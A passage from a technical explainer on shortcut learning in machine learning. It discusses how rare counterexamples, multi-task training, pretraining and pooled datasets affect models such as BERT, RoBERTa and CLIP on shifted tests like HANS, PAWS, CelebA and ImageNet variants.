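Both training sets do contain counterexamples. Tu and colleagues counted 727 among the 393,000 pairs in MultiNLI, or one in 540, and 247 among the 364,000 Quora pairs, or one in about 1,470. A model that got all of them wrong would lose 0.19 percentage points of training accuracy on MultiNLI and 0.07 on Quora. (The MultiNLI count depends on how one defines overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 261, of which 133 had a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule for everything else.)

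### Pretraining and the same counterexamples

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models and a randomly initialized BERT on each target dataset. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Model | Pretraining text | HANS | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, from scratch | None | 49.9% | 40.6% |
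| BERT base | 16 GB | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT large | 16 GB | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining clearly helped on HANS, where BERT base scored 62.5% and RoBERTa large scored 77.1%. If the models still got nearly every entailment right, BERT base got about a quarter of the non-entailments right and RoBERTa large got about half. On PAWS, pretraining made little difference, and every model did much worse than one that always answered "not a paraphrase".

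Pretraining apparently improved accuracy on HANS by making the models better at learning from counterexamples, but they still needed counterexamples in the training data. The team tested whether the models had instead learned from the pretraining text that word overlap is unreliable. They sorted the non-entailment pairs in MultiNLI by how many of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell. With 6.4% removed, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining, although RoBERTa large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't cause a similar drop.

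The few hundred clearest cases may not account for the whole effect. The 6.4% appears to be a share of the full training set, in which case it amounts to about 25,000 pairs. Most of those pairs must have had only partial overlap, and the models could have learned from them too.

### Why rare cases take longer to learn

BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Within MultiNLI, accuracy on held-out non-entailment pairs with at least 80% overlap also levelled off late, around the tenth pass, and the training loss on such pairs took more than 15 passes to get close to zero.

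The rarity of counterexamples helps explain the delay. With 32 pairs in a batch, one pass through MultiNLI takes about 12,300 updates, and at most 727 of them include one of the clearest counterexamples. In the rest, relying on overlap does little or no harm. As in the gradient starvation example, the counterexamples supply a growing share of the gradient once the model classifies most other pairs confidently, but what it learns from them barely changes its average accuracy.

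On CelebA, long training mostly led models to memorise the counterexamples. Here, BERT's accuracy also rose on counterexamples it had not trained on, so it must have learned something more general. Tu and colleagues leave open why pretrained models don't overfit these few examples. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes significantly improves its score on HANS. Stopping training when average accuracy levels off therefore tends to be too early for the rare cases.

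Models probably need more counterexamples as well as more training time to do well on PAWS. When the team trained models directly on about 12,000 pairs from each test, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS, and have more complicated grammar. A few hundred examples may be enough to learn the patterns in HANS but too few for PAWS.

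### What the related tasks added

When MultiNLI was the target dataset in the multi-task experiments, the auxiliary datasets were SNLI, Quora Question Pairs and PAWS. When Quora was the target, they were MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS. Each set added nearly a million training pairs. The table compares base-sized models trained on the target dataset alone with those trained on all the datasets together.

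| Test | BERT, alone | BERT, with related tasks | RoBERTa, alone | RoBERTa, with related tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5% | 83.7% | 87.4% | 86.4% |
| HANS | 62.5% | 68.2% | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| Quora | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| PAWS (Quora) | 36.1% | 45.9% | 42.6% | 51.7% |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 46.9% | 52.0% | 49.6% | 57.7% |

Training on related tasks improved both BERT and RoBERTa on PAWS, but only BERT on HANS. RoBERTa large didn't improve on HANS either (77.1% without related tasks and 75.7% with them). Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's pretraining already lets it learn what it can from the counterexamples in MultiNLI.

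Their claim that multi-task learning doesn't hurt ordinary accuracy is slightly overstated. MultiNLI accuracy fell by 0.8 points for BERT and 1.0 for RoBERTa, more than the variation between runs. These losses are small, but clear counterexamples make up only 0.19% of MultiNLI. On new data with the same proportions, a model would lose more accuracy from this training than it could gain by getting every such counterexample right.

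Most of BERT's gain on HANS came from the lexical overlap version of the assumption, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. Accuracy on the other two versions rose less, from 59.1% to 61.9% for constituents and from 52.7% to 53.1% for subsequences. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MultiNLI are of the lexical kind, so the related tasks helped most where the target dataset already had the most counterexamples.

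When someone knows what the shortcut is, adding counterexamples directly works much better than training on related tasks. Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the Quora training data, and BERT's accuracy on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0% with no loss on ordinary questions. Nearly a million pairs from related tasks raised accuracy on PAWS by ten points, which was still less accurate than always answering "not a paraphrase".

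McCoy and colleagues also got high scores on HANS by adding 30,000 pairs made from the same templates, but the models sometimes learned narrow patterns. When the added data included passive sentences only in examples of non-entailment, BERT got every passive entailment in the test wrong. It had probably learned that a passive premise means "not entailed", much as training on HELP partly replaced one direction of inference with the other.

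### Which counterexamples matter

Training on related tasks could help in two ways. The auxiliary data might contain counterexamples that discourage the shortcut, or the extra training might help the model learn from the counterexamples in the target dataset. Tu and colleagues tested these explanations by removing counterexamples from one dataset at a time. They trained BERT with Quora as the target dataset and MultiNLI as the auxiliary one, and removed either 228 counterexamples from Quora or 727 from MultiNLI. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random pairs.

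| Removed | Accuracy on PAWS when removed from Quora (target) | Accuracy on PAWS when removed from MultiNLI (auxiliary) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Random pairs | 44.3% | 45.0% |
| Counterexamples | 38.2% | 44.3% |

Removing 228 pairs, or 0.06% of the Quora data, eliminated 7.7 of the 9.8 points that BERT had gained from the related tasks. Removing three times as many counterexamples from MultiNLI had about the same effect as removing random pairs.

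The separate output layers may explain this. A counterexample in MultiNLI can change the shared representation, but it can't directly change the layer that classifies question pairs as paraphrases or not. If that layer has learned from Quora that overlap means "paraphrase", only Quora pairs can correct it. Deep feature reweighting works on a similar principle, since it retrains the last layer on examples from the target task.

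The team didn't train a model on Quora alone with the 228 counterexamples removed, so the 38.2% has no exact baseline. A model trained on Quora alone scores 36.1% with the counterexamples and might have scored as little as 31% without them, the score expected from relying only on overlap. The related tasks could therefore have added anywhere from two to about seven points, even with no clear counterexamples in the target dataset.

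HANS, which contains 15,000 more counterexamples, also seems to have stayed in the auxiliary data when the team removed the counterexamples from MultiNLI. Removing all of HANS in another run lowered the score by only 0.6 points, which suggests that its counterexamples had little effect, but no run removed both sets together. With MultiNLI as the target, leaving out PAWS lowered accuracy on HANS by 3.6 points, and leaving out Quora, which is six times as large as PAWS, lowered it by 5.0. Both differences are close to the variation between runs, so outside counterexamples may have helped there.

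The results are good evidence that related tasks can make a few counterexamples in the target dataset more useful. They don't show that this is the only way such tasks help, or that it holds for other kinds of data. The two tasks studied both compare pairs of English sentences and have word overlap as the shortcut, and the removal experiment covers one model on one of them. The test has 677 pairs, so the drop of 7.7 points is about 52 answers. Choosing related tasks also takes some judgement, although less than writing counterexamples to a known shortcut.

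### When a second task makes things worse

Joint training does not always help with cases that the training data lacks. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, trained image networks to name an object and its viewing angle. For example, the training images might show Ford Thunderbirds only from the front and Mitsubishi Lancers only from the side, and a network would then have to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

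The researchers arranged their images in a grid with a row for each category and a column for each viewpoint. They held out one combination from every row and column, then trained models on some or all of the rest, keeping the total number of images the same. One dataset had 15,000 realistic computer-generated pictures of five car models from five ranges of viewing angles. Others had photographs of toy vehicles, or handwritten digits that varied in position or size.

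They compared a shared network, which had common layers and a separate output for each task, with two separate networks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on combinations that appeared in training, but the separate networks did much better on the held-out combinations. In MIT News' *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, senior author Xavier Boix said the team spent weeks thinking the result might be a bug.

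Separate networks beat a widened shared network even with an eighth as many neurons in total, so size does not explain the difference. Networks that shared only their early layers were in between in accuracy, which fell steadily as they shared more layers.

Madan and colleagues suggest that the two tasks need opposite things from a neuron. To help name a car from a new angle, a neuron should respond to one model and ignore the viewpoint. To help judge the angle of any car, it should do the reverse. They measure this specialisation, for a neuron that responds mainly to category, by

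√(selectivity × invariance)

Selectivity is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the neuron's average activity for its preferred category and b is its average for the others. Invariance is 1 minus the difference between the neuron's highest and lowest average activity across viewpoints of the preferred category. For example, if a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and average activity ranges from 0.7 to 0.9 across viewpoints, selectivity is 0.6, invariance is 0.8 and the score is 0.69. Neurons in the separate networks had higher scores, and scores rose along with accuracy on the held-out combinations. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that specialisation improves accuracy.

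The two studies are compatible because their conditions differ so much. Paraphrase and inference both require attention to word order, whereas naming a car and judging its angle require a network to ignore different things. Tu and colleagues added outside data and started from pretrained models. Madan and colleagues used no pretraining, and both of their tasks labelled the same images, so the second task added labels but no images. Their held-out combinations also had no training examples, and Tu and colleagues found that related tasks added little in that situation.

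Madan and colleagues show that a network can sometimes handle a combination it wasn't trained on. As they included more of the other combinations in training, with the number of images fixed, accuracy on the held-out ones rose, though accuracy on familiar combinations fell somewhat. Tu and colleagues' conclusion that models don't extrapolate to unseen patterns is therefore too broad if it includes new combinations of familiar things.

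### Larger language models

Researchers still train on MultiNLI and test on HANS, as in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026). The results for models much larger than BERT are broadly consistent with the idea that counterexamples in the target dataset are important, although the experiments didn't include joint training.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on only 128 MultiNLI examples. The 30-billion-parameter OPT model scored 89.0% on MultiNLI and 59.3% on HANS, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model scored 87.4% and 61.5%. A random sample of 128 pairs would contain less than one clear counterexample on average, at the rate Tu and colleagues counted. Scale and pretraining did not make up for the shortage of counterexamples, though three runs per model leave a wide margin of error.

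Boglioni and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model that does well on one such test also does well on others. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and removed the part of each score that ordinary accuracy could predict. They then checked whether the remainders for different tests rose and fell together. For some pairs of tests they did, for others they moved in opposite directions, and the pattern changed from model to model. An improvement on PAWS is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle a different shortcut.

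Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, came closer to the removal experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on varying amounts of MultiNLI, then trained it further on sentence pairs generated by a similar model. In one version of the new data, every entailment had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS non-entailments with lexical overlap then fell towards zero. This test is harsher than removing counterexamples because it also made overlap a perfect predictor of the label.

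Unfiltered generated data did no consistent harm. By Zhang and Pavlick's counts, about 8% of its complete-overlap pairs were counterexamples, compared with about 10% in MultiNLI, so the generator had largely reproduced MultiNLI's skewed proportions.

Results from models that answer questions about images suggest that outside counterexamples can sometimes help more than they did for BERT. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), such models scored 31 to 50 points lower on questions where a spurious correlation misled them than on questions without one. Fine-tuning on examples of many spurious correlations improved accuracy on questions with correlations that were not in the fine-tuning data. These examples may have helped more because they were more varied, since HANS covers only one family of shortcuts. But accuracy on the ordinary questions fell as the share of these examples in the fine-tuning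 data rose.

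## What pretraining can and cannot correct

Pretraining improved BERT's accuracy on HANS only while MultiNLI still contained counterexamples, and it made little difference on PAWS. Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer a more general account of when pretraining helps. As a rule of thumb, they conclude, it helps with inputs unlike anything in the target dataset, but not with a skew inside the dataset. Their argument has four steps:

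1. Pretraining affects the finished model only through the weights with which fine-tuning begins.
2. On the kinds of input that the target dataset contains, fine-tuning leads to the same answers whatever the starting weights were.
3. On other kinds of input, the answers still depend on the starting weights.
4. A model that relies on a shortcut fails on kinds of input that the target dataset does contain, though too rarely.

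If this argument is right, pretraining can help a classifier trained on daytime photographs cope with night scenes. It can't help with the cat on the lawn if the training data already include a few such cats. The first step of the argument just describes fine-tuning, and the last follows from the definition of an in-support shift, but the claims about starting weights need evidence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove those claims for a simple model, then test them on real networks.

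### A proof for linear models

The simple model is logistic regression. It multiplies each feature of an input x by a weight, adds up the results to get a score w · x, and answers +1 if the score is positive. Training minimises the sum of ln(1 + e^(−y(w · x))) over the examples, where y is the label. The proof has two conditions. The training inputs must lie in a subspace W with fewer dimensions than the full space of inputs, which means that some feature, or some combination of features, is always zero in the training data. The loss must also have a minimum. Gradient descent with a suitable learning rate then converges to

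ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to W)

where w* lies in W and depends only on the training data.

Each example changes the weights by a multiple of its own input. Every update therefore lies in W, the span of those inputs, and the part of the weights orthogonal to W never changes. The loss has a single minimum within W, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

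Suppose that all four inputs in a dataset are the point (1, 0), and that three have the label +1 and one has the label −1. The loss is

3 ln(1 + e^(−w₁)) + ln(1 + e^(w₁))

The slope of the loss is zero when e^(w₁) = 3, so the first weight converges to ln 3 = 1.10 from any starting value. The second weight doesn't appear in the loss and keeps its starting value. Every model trained on these data therefore gives the input (1, 0) a 75% chance of being positive. For the input (1, 1), whose second feature is zero throughout the training data, the chance depends on where the second weight started. It is 75% for a starting value of 0, 96% for 2, and 29% for −2. Pretraining can therefore change the prediction for the unfamiliar input, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

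### Effective robustness

Pretrained models are usually more accurate on everything, so a higher score on unfamiliar data might only reflect better general performance. To test the claim on real networks, Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use *effective robustness*, which compares a pretrained model's performance on unfamiliar data with that of models trained from scratch that do equally well on the ordinary test.

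For many datasets, models trained from scratch follow a regular trend: the better they do on the ordinary test, the better they do on the shifted one. The trend is close to a straight line after a transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Researchers fit the slope a and intercept b of this line to the models trained from scratch, and then calculate

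effective robustness = shifted accuracy − Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b)

For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model that scores 84% on the ordinary test should score about 69% on the shifted one. If it scores 75% instead, its effective robustness is six percentage points. A model with an effective robustness of zero may still make fewer mistakes on the shifted data than other models, but its score there is no better than its ordinary score predicts.

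By this measure, the benefits of pretraining vary greatly between test sets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted the line to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then tested 55 models that others had pretrained on larger collections and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet Sketch, a set of sketches of the same kinds of object. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs closely resembling the original, the highest effective robustness among the 55 was 1.80 percentage points. The largest of these models had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned images, so a lack of scale probably doesn't explain the small gain.

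### Artificial and natural shifts

The team altered ImageNet in four ways to find out what separates the two cases. Two changes affect only how often things occur together, and the other two introduce something new.

| Shift | Training images | Test images | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint (in-support) | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
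| Class frequencies (in-support) | 500 classes supply 20% of the images, the other 500 supply 80% | Proportions reversed | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint (out-of-support) | No tint | Random tint | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The pretrained models were CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and AugReg, another image model of the same design. The team fine-tuned them in several ways, including training the last layer first so that early updates would do less damage to the pretrained features. None of these variations gave effective robustness on the in-support shifts. (The baseline here is less secure than in the ImageNet-V2 comparison, because it comes from one model at successive stages of training, not from many models.)

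The team also varied the share of training images that had their class's specific tint. Effective robustness stayed close to zero except when the share reached 90%, when it was higher. That exception resembles BERT's results on rare counterexamples.

Natural shifts are harder to classify as in-support or out-of-support, so the team sorted three collections image by image, using a classifier that estimates whether an image came from ImageNet. One of the collections, ImageNet-R, contains images such as paintings, sculptures and cartoons. An image counted as out-of-support if it was less than a fifth as likely to appear in ImageNet as in the new collection.

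| Collection | In-support images | Out-of-support images | Effective robustness, in-support | Effective robustness, out-of-support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 | Very small | Very small |
| ImageNet Sketch | 162 | 50,727 | Small | Large |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 | Small | Large |

Out-of-support images tend to be harder, which leaves more room for improvement. Reweighting them to match the difficulty of the in-support images reduced the pretrained models' advantage, but it remained large for sketches and renditions.

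The results for sketches and renditions fit the rule of thumb, though with only 162 sketches, a single model's accuracy on them is uncertain by up to eight points either way. The ImageNet-V2 results fit it less well. The procedure put 81% of ImageNet-V2's images in the out-of-support part, yet pretraining gave almost no effective robustness there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 contains harder photographs and doesn't require models to extrapolate. They also find it difficult to tell its two parts apart by eye. The classifier probably picked up differences between the collections that have little to do with recognising objects. If so, "out-of-support" in this test means only that a network can tell the images apart, which doesn't ensure that pretraining will help.

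### Combining pretraining with balanced data

If pretraining and rebalancing correct different failures, a model should benefit from both. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on WILDS-FMoW, a collection of satellite images. Its test images are from later years (2016 and 2017) than its training images (2002 to 2012), and models tend to do worse on regions with few training images. They measured worst-region accuracy for a pretrained CLIP model, for deep feature reweighting (DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data), and for the two combined.

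Pretraining and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. An image counted as corrected if, over 64 runs, the baseline usually got it wrong and the improved model usually got it right. The set of images that pretraining corrected had little overlap with the set that DFR corrected, and the combined method corrected most of the images in each set. This is good evidence that pretraining and DFR do different things.

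The satellite result is weaker evidence that DFR removed a shortcut. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that the satellite test uses images from later years and does not reverse the spurious correlations in the training data. DFR also retrained the last layer on validation images from outside the training distribution, so some of its benefit may come from those newer images. In an artificial version of the test, every small image had both a misleading tint and an unfamiliar black border, so it isn't surprising that pretraining and balancing corrected more of the same images.

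The CelebA experiment applies the same idea to a very small dataset. If pretraining can handle extrapolation, the fine-tuning data must be free of the skew but need not be varied. The team took 32 photographs of women and used the image editor InstructPix2Pix to change blond hair to brown or black, and other hair to blond. The editor sometimes altered skin tone or eye colour too, so they kept only the changes inside the outline of the hair. The 32 originals and 32 edited copies made a dataset of 64 images in which only hair colour predicted the label.

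A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had very little effective robustness. The same model fine-tuned on the 64 edited images had high average accuracy and considerably higher effective robustness. Models trained from scratch on edited images were also robust, but they needed many more images to reach similar accuracy and were worse at generalizing from women to men. The edited images included no men, so the fine-tuned model's ability to generalize to them must have come from its pretrained features. A simpler set of 64 unedited photographs, half of blond women and half of non-blond women, also worked well, though less well than the edited set.

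Some of the robustness probably came from training the model so little. The model was already a usable classifier, built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", before it saw any CelebA labels. Sixteen passes over a single batch of 64 images amount to 16 updates, whereas 16 passes over CelebA take more than 5,000 even with the largest batches the team tried. Fine-tuning a model on 64 ordinary CelebA photographs would show how much of the difference comes from removing the skew. The method also took more work than the figure of 64 suggests, since the team chose the training settings by averaging over 32 such datasets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images.

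### Networks that can fit every example

The linear proof requires the loss to have a minimum. If a model can classify every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights always lowers the loss further, so there is no minimum. Large networks are often in this position. The CelebA model of Sagawa and colleagues, for instance, fitted nearly all the blond men in its training data. Many different sets of weights then fit the training data about equally well but can give different predictions for a new photograph of a blond man.

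The subspace in the theorem also differs from the range of familiar inputs. A thousand photographs span at most a thousand dimensions, but each photograph can have tens of thousands of pixels. So almost any new photograph, even from the same source, lies partly outside the subspace, where the starting weights still have an effect.

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that can fit all its examples. In a *diagonal linear network*, the output is a weighted sum of the features, but each weight β is built from products of numbers in two layers. The gradient for a number in one layer depends on the matching number in the other, so the weight of a feature that pretraining has strengthened can change faster during fine-tuning. The researchers reset the output to zero before fine-tuning, so pretraining can affect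 the result only through what the first layer learned.

They prove that fine-tuning, if it continues until the training error is zero, arrives at the solution with the smallest penalty among all those that fit. The size of the initial weights in each layer determines the form of the penalty:

- The sum of |β|, which favours using few features and ignores pretraining.
- The sum of β²/|β_pre|, where β_pre is the weight after pretraining, which favours features that pretraining strengthened.
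- The sum of β², which spreads the weight over many features and ignores pretraining.
- An intermediate form that partly favours both small numbers of features and features already learned.

The penalty β²/|β_pre| alone can show how pretraining could affect a skew inside the data. In a set of ten training examples, a feature is +1 where it points to the right answer and −1 where it points to the wrong one. The core feature is +1 in all ten, while the shortcut is +1 in nine and −1 in the tenth, the counterexample. Each example also has ten incidental details of its own, each with a pretrained weight of 1, which the model can use to memorise it. Fine-tuning has to make the output exactly 1 for every training example.

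| Pretrained weight of core feature | Pretrained weight of shortcut | Core feature after fine-tuning | Shortcut after fine-tuning | Output on a new counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.17 (right) |
| 9 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.80 (right) |
| 1 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.21 (wrong) |

All three models fit the ten training examples perfectly, including the counterexample. They differ on a new counterexample because they memorised different amounts. So when a network has room to memorise, its starting weights can still affect how it handles familiar kinds of input. Pretraining could reduce or increase reliance on a shortcut, depending on which feature it strengthened.

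*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) proves that, for the same type of network, pretraining can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. Suppose that s of d features matter for the target task, and that pretraining has found all but m of them, with the right signs and no irrelevant features. If the data contain no noise, fine-tuning needs on the order of s + m ln d examples, whereas training without pretraining needs on the order of s ln d. For example, if 20 of 10,000 features matter and pretraining has found 18, fine-tuning needs about 38 examples, compared with 184 without pretraining, ignoring constants that the theory doesn't fix.

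These theorems use random features, none of which is a shortcut linked to the core feature. The experiments that Anguita and colleagues ran on real networks measured ordinary test accuracy, for example after pretraining on 98 kinds of object and fine-tuning on two more. They confirm that the size of the initial weights affects how well a fine-tuned network does, but they don't test the effect of a skew. The theory therefore shows that pretraining might help with familiar kinds of input. In practice, that depends on whether pretraining strengthens core features enough relative to shortcuts, and the near-zero results for tinted images and for CelebA suggest that it often doesn't.

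### Stopping before convergence

The linear theorem also assumes that training runs to the end. In the example with four points, suppose the first weight starts at −2 and each step follows the gradient of the average loss with a learning rate of 1. After four steps the weight is −0.03, so the model still answers −1 for an input that is positive three times out of four. After five steps the weight is 0.22 and the answer becomes +1. Before training ends, the starting weights can therefore affect the answer even at the one point where the model has data.

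*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for large networks. Models pretrained on larger datasets had effective robustness partway through fine-tuning but lost it by the time training converged. This robustness was greater when the pretraining data were larger, more diverse and more difficult. Partway through fine-tuning, these models also correctly classified 10% of the examples that every other model in the comparison got wrong. The linear theorem predicts this loss of robustness for in-support shifts, but for out-of-support shifts it predicts that the starting weights keep their influence. That influence may not last in a deep network, because fine-tuning also changes the features.

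Cohen-Wang and colleagues saw the same effect with the spurious tint. CLIP can classify ImageNet objects from the class names alone, so before fine-tuning it has not learned the link between tint and class. Fine-tuning with a low learning rate or for few passes left the model close to that starting point, and it kept substantial effective robustness even though the shift was in-support. But its accuracy was generally lower on both the ordinary and shifted tests, so they regard these settings as unreasonable in practice. Someone who fine-tunes a model on skewed data and picks settings by accuracy on the ordinary test will choose ones that remove the robustness.

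The limit therefore applies more to fine-tuning on skewed data than to pretraining itself. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging an untuned model with a fine-tuned one can help even when a skew is the main problem, because the untuned model has never seen the skewed dataset. Such averages sometimes improve robustness without lowering ordinary accuracy. *StarFT* (2025) instead uses text descriptions during fine-tuning to discourage the model from adopting spurious rules. This made robustness more consistent across many benchmarks, but according to the paper, it remains unclear which parts of a pretrained model's knowledge make it robust.

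Changing fewer weights doesn't always preserve robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that retraining only the last layer often produces a more robust model than full fine-tuning. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite for a set of six image domains, such as real photographs and quick drawings. Accuracy on new domains averaged 61% after retraining only the last layer and 73% after full fine-tuning. These figures aren't adjusted for how well each model learned the task, so the models with a retrained last layer may have scored lower because they learned it less well. Their effective robustness could still have been higher.

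### Are rare counterexamples out of support?

The results of BERT and RoBERTa on HANS look like an exception to the rule that pretraining does not help with in-support shifts. The shift is in-support because MultiNLI contains the counterexamples, yet the pretrained models did better than a BERT trained from scratch, which scored about 50%. If other models trained from scratch also stay near 50%, whatever their score on MultiNLI, effective robustness is about 13 points for BERT base and 27 for RoBERTa large, when the rule implies it should be near zero.

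Cohen-Wang and colleagues reply that a very rare case is almost the same as a missing one. They compare the HANS result to their own test, in which 90% of the training images had a tint specific to their class and the other 10% had a random tint. They suggest that the pretrained models extrapolated better from this small number of randomly tinted images. They argue that pretraining can help to a limited extent in such cases but does not remove the underlying problem of the skew.

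Rarity is a plausible explanation, but it can't be the whole one. Blond men make up less than 1% of the CelebA training data, a much smaller share than the randomly tinted images, yet pretraining gave very little effective robustness on CelebA. The number of counterexamples doesn't explain the difference either, since CelebA has nearly twice as many blond men as MultiNLI has clear counterexamples to word overlap.

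When Tu and colleagues removed the high-overlap counterexamples from MultiNLI, the cases that HANS tests went from rare to mostly missing in the training data. If pretraining helped models like BERT by letting them extrapolate to cases outside that data, their advantage on HANS should have survived or grown, but most of the pretrained models lost it.

Pretraining seems to reduce the number of counterexamples a model needs, as in the theory of Declèves and colleagues. A pretrained language model already represents word order to some extent, so a few hundred counterexamples can teach it to use word order in the new task, whereas a model trained from scratch also has to learn the representation from those same examples. With no counterexamples, the fine-tuning data doesn't favour word order over word overlap, so the result depends on which one the pretrained model represents more strongly.

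This reading also fits the results on tinted images. When half of the images have a random tint, a model trained from scratch has hundreds of counterexamples in every class, and pretraining adds little beyond a general improvement in accuracy. At 90% skew, the model has closer to a hundred per class, and pretraining begins to help. The reading is compatible with the practical advice of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because it still implies that someone has to supply counterexamples. It doesn't explain the CelebA result, unless networks memorise individual blond men much more easily than individual sentence pairs.

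### Newer tests and criticisms

Later work on images has mostly supported the claim that pretraining doesn't remove a skew. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a preliminary test on CelebA of a standard image network pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining helped, but it did not significantly close the gap with a *generative classifier* trained from scratch, which learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that makes a new image most probable. Changing the training method helped more against the shortcut here than adding a large amount of outside data.

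Skewed data can bias a model through its last layer alone. *How robust are pre-trained models to distribution shift?* makes this point about models pretrained without labels, and therefore trains the last layer on data from outside the skewed distribution to judge the pretrained features separately. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) kept a pretrained network's features fixed and trained a linear classifier on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a nearby object are both shortcuts. The classifier's overall accuracy was 81.18%, but its worst-group accuracy was 38.71%. Fine-tuning can't have damaged the features, because they were never trained on the skewed labels. A classifier trained on skewed labels can rely on the shortcut even when the features are good.

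The same paper tested three methods that remove a shortcut from the features after a language model has named it. All of them made things worse, with worst-group accuracies of 3.23%, 8.06% and 11.29%. (All the worst-group figures are multiples of 1/62, so the group may contain as few as 62 images.)

Other recent criticism concerns effective robustness itself. The measure depends on a straight-line trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues deliberately chose shifts for which that trend was strong. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that test sets on which the two accuracies rise together are poorly suited to studying shortcuts. If a shortcut raises accuracy on the ordinary test and lowers it on the shifted one, the models that rely on it most should do better on the first and worse on the second. A rising trend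 therefore suggests that the test set contains no harmful change in the shortcut. Olawale Salaudeen worked on that paper, and in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* he criticises the assumption that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

ImageNet-V2 therefore reveals little about shortcuts, even if many pretrained models fail to improve on it. The spurious tint and CelebA tests are more informative because the experimenters knew what the shortcut was. However, the tint test only randomises the tint. Making the tint point to the wrong class would penalise reliance on it more heavily.

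A regular trend can also come from averaging over dissimilar examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of similar examples within widely used test sets on which higher accuracy on ordinary data did not go with higher accuracy on shifted data (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). An effective robustness near zero for a whole test set could therefore hide gains on some kinds of image and losses on others. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) add that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the trend (*Accuracy on the wrong line*). This reversal doesn't undermine the figures from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who checked that their baselines followed a line, but it limits the shifts to which their method applies.

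The evidence is less direct for large language models. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) took pretrained models and trained them further on artificial tasks in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers with two methods that learn from judgements of which answers are better (DPO and KTO). The models often did worse with 90% than with 10%, but not always, and DPO and KTO were relatively robust on mathematical reasoning. Extensive pretraining evidently doesn't make a language model immune to skew in later training data. But because every model was pretrained, we can't tell from this study how much worse the models would have done without pretraining.

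## Pooling datasets from several sources

*Pooling* is a simpler way to use outside data than pretraining or multi-task learning. Engineers combine datasets that have the same labels and train one model on all of them. Medical researchers often pool data because one hospital may have few patients with a given disease. The extra data may include counterexamples that the target dataset lacks. But pooling can also create a shortcut that none of the individual datasets had.

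### How two hospitals make a shortcut

An X-ray contains traces of the equipment and software that produced it. Within one hospital, these traces can't help a model detect pneumonia if they appear on every patient's image. In data pooled from two hospitals, they show which hospital an image came from, and this helps the model predict pneumonia if the disease is more common at one hospital than at the other.

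*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the size and pneumonia rate of two public chest X-ray datasets, MIMIC and NIH. The numbers of patients with and without pneumonia can be calculated from those figures.

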